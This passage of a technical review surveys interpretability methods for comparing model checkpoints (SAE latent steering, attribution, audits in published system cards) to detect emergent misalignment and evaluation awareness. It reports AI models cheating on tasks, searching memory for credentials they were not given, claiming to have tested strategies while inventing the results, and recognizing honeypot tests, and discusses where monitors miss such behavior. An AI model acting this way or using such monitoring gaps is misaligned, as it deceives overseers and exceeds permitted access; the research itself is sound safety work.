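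They also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same top-200 lists in three of the models. At the best strength that kept answers coherent, the average rate of misaligned answers was 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents. A high rank on the list is therefore almost no evidence that a latent affects misalignment. The labels helped, but four out of five latents with promising labels still failed.

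Steering can also change behavior more than fine-tuning did. Steering one latent in Gemma 3 27B raised the misalignment rate to 62%, while the worst fine-tuned version reached 35%. To claim that a rise in a latent explains a behavior, a researcher should also steer by about the amount the latent rose during fine-tuning. A latent that produces the behavior only at ten times that amount might be useful for controlling the behavior without being its cause.

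Ablation gives more direct evidence. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, zeroed ten misalignment-related latents in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and of Qwen2.5 7B. Misalignment fell considerably in both models but not to zero. The same latents had also risen, though by less, in models trained on good medical advice, so part of their rise came from something other than the harm in the data.

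### The latents that fell most

OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), uses the same SAE to examine the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. Steering several of them up made the misaligned models behave well again. The best was latent #-1, whose activity fell most. Steering it up brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with under 1% of answers incoherent, whereas the other effective latents made answers less coherent. Latent #-1 fires most strongly on the token that opens each assistant message, so OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

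Compositional bias would do the most harm with falling latents, because a TopK SAE like this one can make an unchanged latent appear to fall.

Steering only partly protects against this error, because adding a direction to the activations works the same way whether or not the latent's activity really fell. Suppose a politeness signal in the activations is unchanged, but stronger latents have pushed its latent out of the top 64. Steering that latent up could still make a malicious model polite. The experiment would correctly show that the latent influences behavior, but the claim that fine-tuning suppressed politeness would be false.

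Steering the original model down along a latent is a better test of whether the latent's fall contributed to the behavior. When OpenAI tried this, many of the latents that were best at restoring good behavior caused little misalignment. OpenAI concludes that these latents protect against misalignment but don't drive it. We would also expect this result if their fall had been an artifact or a harmless side effect.

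Displacement is an unlikely explanation for latent #-1. It is the most active of all 2.1 million latents on the token that opens an assistant message, so a few other latents becoming more active could hardly push it out of the top 64. Ranking by the plain difference in activation also reduces this risk, since a latent that barely made the top 64 usually has little activation to lose. The risk is greater for weaker latents further down the list, and when ranking by log fold change.

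Vetter and colleagues found similar results in Gemma 2 9B. Steering up a latent for polite uncertainty cut misalignment after harmful medical training from 27.5% to 1.25%. The public SAEs for that model use JumpReLU thresholds, so competition between latents for places can't explain the fall.

A researcher with a TopK dictionary can check for displacement by comparing each latent's value before the top-k selection. If a latent's value is the same in both models, only the values of the latents competing with it changed. The researcher can also steer with latents that have similar labels but did not fall. If these restore good behavior as well as the latents that fell, the steering result is not evidence that the fall mattered.

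### Attribution

Steering with every latent would take far too long, so researchers need a cheaper way to choose candidates. Attribution estimates the effect of ablating each latent from a single gradient calculation. In Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, the score of latent $i$ at token $t$ is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(\mathbf{g}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{x}_t-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

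Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation vector, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is its average over many prompts, and $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient of the loss on a particular answer. A score of 0.1 means that resetting this direction to its average would raise the loss by about 0.1, making the answer less likely. A latent gets a high score only if its direction is unusually active and the answer depends on it.

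To focus on one behavior, they take a misaligned and an acceptable answer to the same prompt, calculate the score for each, and subtract. They average the scores over the tokens of the prompt. The model reads the prompt before it writes either answer, so the activations are identical and only the gradients differ:

$$\delta_{i,t}-\delta'_{i,t} = -\big((\mathbf{g}_t-\mathbf{g}'_t)\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)\,\big((\mathbf{x}_t-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

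This avoids both composition effects when measuring activity, because the text is the same for both answers and the formula uses the activation vector directly instead of the TopK output. The gradients can still reflect other differences between the answers, such as length or topic.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on two models. They used 35 pairs of answers from a model that gave malicious answers after training on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, they compared the 100 latents that had the highest attribution scores to the 100 whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the latents chosen by attribution could increase or decrease the behavior through steering, and their average effect was larger. The same latent, related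 to provocative political rhetoric, came first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

They expect activation differences to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, when the model learns many behaviors at once. This seems likely, because more of the changed latents would be irrelevant to any one behavior. But attribution needs examples of a known behavior, and it finds the latents behind that behavior whether or not fine-tuning changed them, so it doesn't replace a comparison of models.

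The approximation also has limits. Guo and colleagues compared gradient-based predictions with real ablations in four models. Among ablations that had any effect, the predictions got its direction right 91% to 97% of the time. Predictions based on how a latent's activation varied with the output across prompts were right only 17% to 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing, partly because the paper counts a prediction of zero as wrong. For steering, gradients predicted the effects of small changes well, but at five times a latent's maximum activation, most predictions were off by more than half.

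Large changes cause trouble because the gradient describes the network's response only near its current state. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two ways for the method to miss important components. Attention can be saturated, so that a small change does nothing although a large one would, and positive and negative effects can cancel. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, provide a warning score that compares the first term the approximation leaves out with the estimate itself:

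$$R = \frac{|\mathbf{u}^{\top}H\mathbf{u}|}{2\,|\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{g}|}$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the intervention's change to the activations, $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The estimate is probably reliable if $R$ is far below 1, but even its sign could be wrong if $R$ is near 1. Computing the score for one component takes about three times as long as an ordinary gradient calculation, so it is more practical for a shortlist than for two million latents.

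### Predicting behavior on new prompts

None of these tests measures how often users will encounter the behavior. To find out, a researcher can turn the result into a prediction, such as "the fine-tuned model gives more harmful advice", and check it on answers that weren't used to find the result.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* does this using text alone. It collects both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and generates hypotheses about how they differ. For each of 500 held-out prompts, a language model then judges whether the hypothesis applies to the pair of answers and, if so, whether it names the right model. Let $n_+$ be the number of prompts where it applies and names the right model, $n_-$ the number where it names the wrong one, and $n$ the total. Then

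$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

For a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts). The judge named the fine-tuned model on all 17. If the true accuracy were 50%, this would happen about once in 131,000 tries, so the difference is real, but it is rare on ordinary prompts.

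A single combined score would hide this distinction. The net difference between the models, $(n_+ - n_-)/n$, equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). It is 3.4% for the harmful-advice hypothesis, but it would also be 3.4% for a stylistic habit that appeared in every pair of answers and pointed to the right model only 51.7% of the time, which an auditor would treat very differently.

The paper also compares two revisions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and finds that the newer one uses more tables. A direct search for table formatting confirmed this without relying on the judge. It found tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

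The paper tests two ways of generating hypotheses. One uses the SAE method of Jiang and colleagues, and the other has a language model describe the differences, then groups similar descriptions. They did about equally well on accuracy and frequency. The SAE-based descriptions were more literal. For the newer Gemini version, the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, while the language model reported more tables. Only the language-model method detected the large drop in answer length in the Qwen comparison. A researcher may not need latents to find differences that are visible in the answers.

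Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is female. They detected real side effects of the training, shorter and lower-quality answers, but missed the assumption itself. Few of the prompts gave the model an opportunity to reveal the assumption, and even on those it rarely did. Held-out prompts from the same source can't reveal this kind of failure, because they also offer few such opportunities.

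Internal evidence can be more sensitive than a standard behavioral evaluation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. At 5% bad data, the toxic-persona latent was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored zero on the same misalignment test but did worse on separate tests of deception. A rise in a latent already known to control a behavior is therefore a good reason to test more prompts, even when the standard evaluation shows no sign of that behavior.

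## What published audits checked and what a report should state

AI developers have started to compare internal activity between versions of their own models before release. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the published document on how the company tested the model, gives a detailed example. As far as Anthropic knew, this was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release.

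The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. After checking that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across snapshots, they applied it to an early post-training snapshot and to the final model. For several sets of prompts, they ranked latents by how much their activation changed, averaged over tokens. Four sets tempt the model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone or deleting evidence. Others cover opinions and sycophancy, and two serve mainly as controls: random pretraining documents and generic chat questions.

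The main finding was that latents for fake or fictional content rose in the tempting scenarios. The table shows where six latents ranked among the ten largest increases on each set. A dash means the latent was outside the top ten.

| Latent | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
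| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Colons after JSON field names | 6 | – | 4 | 4 |

Anthropic singled out the first four latents and concluded that the model had come to represent these scenarios more strongly as artificial. It calls a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The ranking alone doesn't support this conclusion, since the last two latents appear in three of the four lists, as does the latent for machine-generated text. The researchers chose the four by their meaning, which is reasonable for a first screen. But even if the full list had a known false discovery rate, that rate would not apply to four latents chosen this way.

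Honeypots are artificial scenarios that offer the model a chance to misbehave. On these, the team measured activity only on the prompts, so both snapshots processed the same text. On the other three sets, the team also measured activity on the model's responses. Anthropic acknowledges that the latents could then be reacting to the model's statements that it is being tested, which would be a text-mix effect. The honeypots are therefore the best evidence, and two of the four latents are in the top ten there.

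Latent activity hardly changed on the control prompts taken from pretraining documents, which makes a general increase in activation vector length unlikely, unless it occurred only in conversations. Activity changed a lot on the generic chat questions, also used as controls, but mostly in latents for chat formatting. The latent for fake content wasn't among the ten largest increases on those questions, so its rise seems specific to the tempting scenarios or similar text.

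Both controls use the same two snapshots, so neither is a null comparison. The honeypots also closely resemble scenarios from the model's training, so training on that kind of text could explain some of the change. A version of the model trained without those scenarios would be a useful comparison.

Two latents whose activation fell on the honeypot evaluations respond to mystical-sounding AI personas and to jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic interprets the drop as a sign of better alignment, but doesn't state whether the sparse autoencoder (SAE) limits how many latents can be active at once. If the SAE has such a limit, latents whose activation rose could have displaced these two.

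The team also used a method that needs no dictionary. Logit diff amplification exaggerates the difference between two models' logits, the raw scores behind their next-token probabilities:

$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{final}} - \text{logits}_{\text{earlier}})$$

With $\alpha$ above zero, the model called the honeypots a test more often, and in many cases earlier in its response. No artifact of the SAE can explain this result, so it is good independent support for the claim that evaluation awareness increased.

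### Inhibiting evaluation awareness

The team then steered the final model away from 14 directions related to evaluation awareness. These were the four latents, six others, and four vectors built from contrasting prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. The table compares the results with Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model.

| Test | Mentions being tested, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4 |
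|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not stated |

On the honeypots, steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Steering ten random latents at the same strength had a smaller effect on these mentions and produced no misaligned actions, which is evidence that the result doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. But ten controls are few, since a direction with no special effect would beat all ten about one time in 11. The evidence is convincing mainly because several directions beat them. Other latents that rose on the same prompts, such as the one for JSON colons, would be a stricter control.

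Anthropic also mentions that the directions might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behavior. It considers this explanation less likely, because neither the contrasting prompts nor the texts that activate the latents refer to good or bad behavior.

The latent for fake content became more active during training, and steering the model away from it increased misaligned behavior. Anthropic infers that this rise probably explains part of the model's improvement on these tests, but how much is unknown. The team set the steering strength relative to the typical length of activation vectors and adjusted it to get a visible effect without incoherent answers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the latent fell by only as much as it had risen.

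The team also checked whether the four latents predict behavior without steering. They sampled ten responses from the earlier snapshot to each of the 100 honeypot prompts, because the final model gave too few responses that didn't mention testing. Among responses that didn't mention it, the latents predicted misaligned actions only weakly, and even more weakly when the team used only their activity on the prompt. Anthropic stresses that the latents explain only a small part of the variation in behavior.

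The prompt-only result may also be less certain than one would expect from 1,000 responses. All ten responses to a prompt share the same prompt activations, so there are at most 100 independent values. The card doesn't state whether the analysis allowed for this.

### Before and after post-training in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares the post-trained model with the pretrained model it started from. The team took transcripts in which a post-trained model had misbehaved, cut each off just before the bad action, and had both models continue it. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness (taking more initiative than the user wanted) increased most with post-training. Deception and destructive actions decreased modestly.

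Both models continued the same text, but how the team chose that text could bias the comparison in either direction. The transcripts include only situations in which a post-trained model failed, which tends to exaggerate any increase. But Anthropic notes that the transcripts may already contain subtle misbehavior before the cut, which the pretrained model may simply continue. Having both models continue text that the pretrained model wrote would help separate these effects.

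The team also compared internal activity on matched text. Emotion vectors were about equally active in both models, while vectors for rigorous or careful personas were more active after post-training. Steering toward the careful personas made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. This fits the modest decrease in those actions.

For latents in general, Anthropic found no clear correlation between how much a latent's activity shifted during post-training and how much steering with it affected behavior. It also found that a latent's effect often changed during post-training, which a ranking by activity shift can't show. For example, if a latent's activation stays at 2 while its effect per unit grows from 0.1 to 0.3, its contribution to the behavior grows from 0.2 to 0.6, but its activity shift is zero.

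The direction of an effect can also depend on the steering strength. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Steering a latent for "unsafe and risky code" downward stopped the search, because the model no longer considered it. Steering the same latent upward also reduced the search, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate upward steering increased the misbehavior, and stronger steering led to refusal. A researcher who tried only one strength could easily get the direction of the effect wrong.

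The team searched the training data for phrases or commands from the unwanted behavior and sometimes found examples that had directly reinforced it. Such examples are a simpler explanation than latents, so anyone with access to the training data should probably try this search first.

### From comparing checkpoints to monitoring one model

Anthropic compared checkpoints again for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and mentions a similar analysis for Opus 4.5. Researchers manually inspected the latents that rose or fell most between several checkpoints and found nothing particularly concerning. For example, latents for factual accuracy rose on honesty tests. Latents for AI in science fiction fell on prompts that test for misaligned actions, and Anthropic suggests the model may associate such scenarios less with science fiction.

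The model may still have recognized tests despite that fall. For the same card, the team used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. On the blackmail test, the oracle's descriptions showed very high rates of evaluation awareness that the tested model didn't express.

This figure is also hard to interpret, because the team counted a response if the description of any one of 50 sampled tokens mentioned being tested. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of descriptions did so by mistake and that the mistakes were independent. The method would then flag 64% of responses from a model with no awareness of being tested. The drop in the rate when the team steered the model is more informative, because the team applied the same rule with and without steering.

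Later cards focus more on monitoring a single model. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged transcripts on which a chosen latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a calibration set. This gives each latent a known false-alarm rate, but the chance of a false alarm on any given transcript grows with the number of latents. With 50 independent latents, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged by at least one. The team therefore grouped the flagged transcripts with Claude's help, removed uninteresting groups, and reviewed the most concerning transcripts by hand.

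In June 2026, Anthropic used interpretability to judge whether Claude Mythos 5 was aware that certain reckless actions were transgressive. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a Claude-based investigator that uses a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written explanations. The investigator looks for places where the explanations differ from what the model wrote. In one case, the model claimed to have tested two strategies for a game, but the explanations indicated that it was inventing the results. This analysis used activations from only one early snapshot, so it didn't compare checkpoints.

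Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't verbalize and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team announced a related shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on practical safety problems.

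Anthropic seems to have shifted its emphasis from comparing checkpoints to reading one model's activations, though it may still compare them. Its cards are weak evidence about what other developers do. Reading a single model avoids composition effects between two models, but it can't show what training changed. Written descriptions of activations also need checking, since Anthropic warns that they can include made-up details.

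### How the audits compare

In this table, "not stated" means only that the published account doesn't mention the check. The researchers may still have done it.

| Audit | Same text or own answers | Scale handled | Null comparison | Multiple testing | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Same prompts for honeypots; responses included in other tests | Not stated, but SAE fit checked across snapshots | Control prompts, no null pair stated | Not stated | Steering, with random latents as controls |
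| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Evaluation prompts and transcripts; authorship not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for the changed latents |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Same text | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Steering, with no clear link to changes in activity |
| Bricken and colleagues, stage-wise diffing | Models and data crossed | Compares directions, not activity | Ordinary model on the same data | Not stated | Steering |
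| Minder and colleagues, crosscoders | Same text | Scale difference reported | Not stated | Not stated | Latents added to the base model's activations |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken, dedicated latents | Same text | Exclusive latents set by design, not by size | Shared latents as controls | Not stated | Steering in both models |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Same prompts | Not stated | Mixtures of good and bad training data | Not stated | Steering up and down |
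| *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* | Own answers | One reader for both models; length not corrected | Not stated | Hypotheses checked on held-out prompts | None, since it describes only output |

Causal tests are common in these audits, but the published accounts describe no formal control of false discoveries. Steering partly makes up for this, because a latent that reliably changes behavior is worth knowing about even if its rank was partly luck. But steering only helps with the latents that researchers choose to test, so it can't show what the ranking missed when an audit finds nothing concerning.

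### What a report should state

Outsiders need the following information to judge a comparison. Without it, they may be alarmed by a change that isn't real or doesn't matter, or wrongly conclude that nothing important changed.

- Which checkpoints the researchers compared, and what training came between them. If the earlier checkpoint already has a problem, the comparison can miss it and give false assurance.
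- What text each model read, who wrote it, and how long it was. Different text can cause a false alarm, while text that never elicits the behavior gives false assurance.
- Which model and text the dictionary was trained on, how well it reconstructs each checkpoint, and whether it limits the number of active latents. A poor fit can hide a new direction and give false assurance. A limit can make an unchanged latent appear to fall, which is a false alarm.
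- How the researchers measured change, with the raw totals, the typical length of the activation vectors, and any size factor. Longer vectors can cause a false alarm about many latents at once, and a size factor can give false assurance by removing a real change in most of them.
- How many changes the same analysis reports on a null pair. Without this number, even a long list of changed latents may be a false alarm.
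- How many latents, layers and sets of prompts the researchers searched, and how they chose the latents they describe. Reporting only the most alarming labels from a long list can cause a false alarm.
- How many independent documents, prompts and training runs there were, and how small a change the analysis could detect. Without this, a study with too little data can give false assurance.
- Which steering strengths and control directions the researchers used, and how those strengths compare with the change during training. An effect that appears only under extreme steering can cause a false alarm, and testing a single strength can give false assurance if the effect appears only at another.
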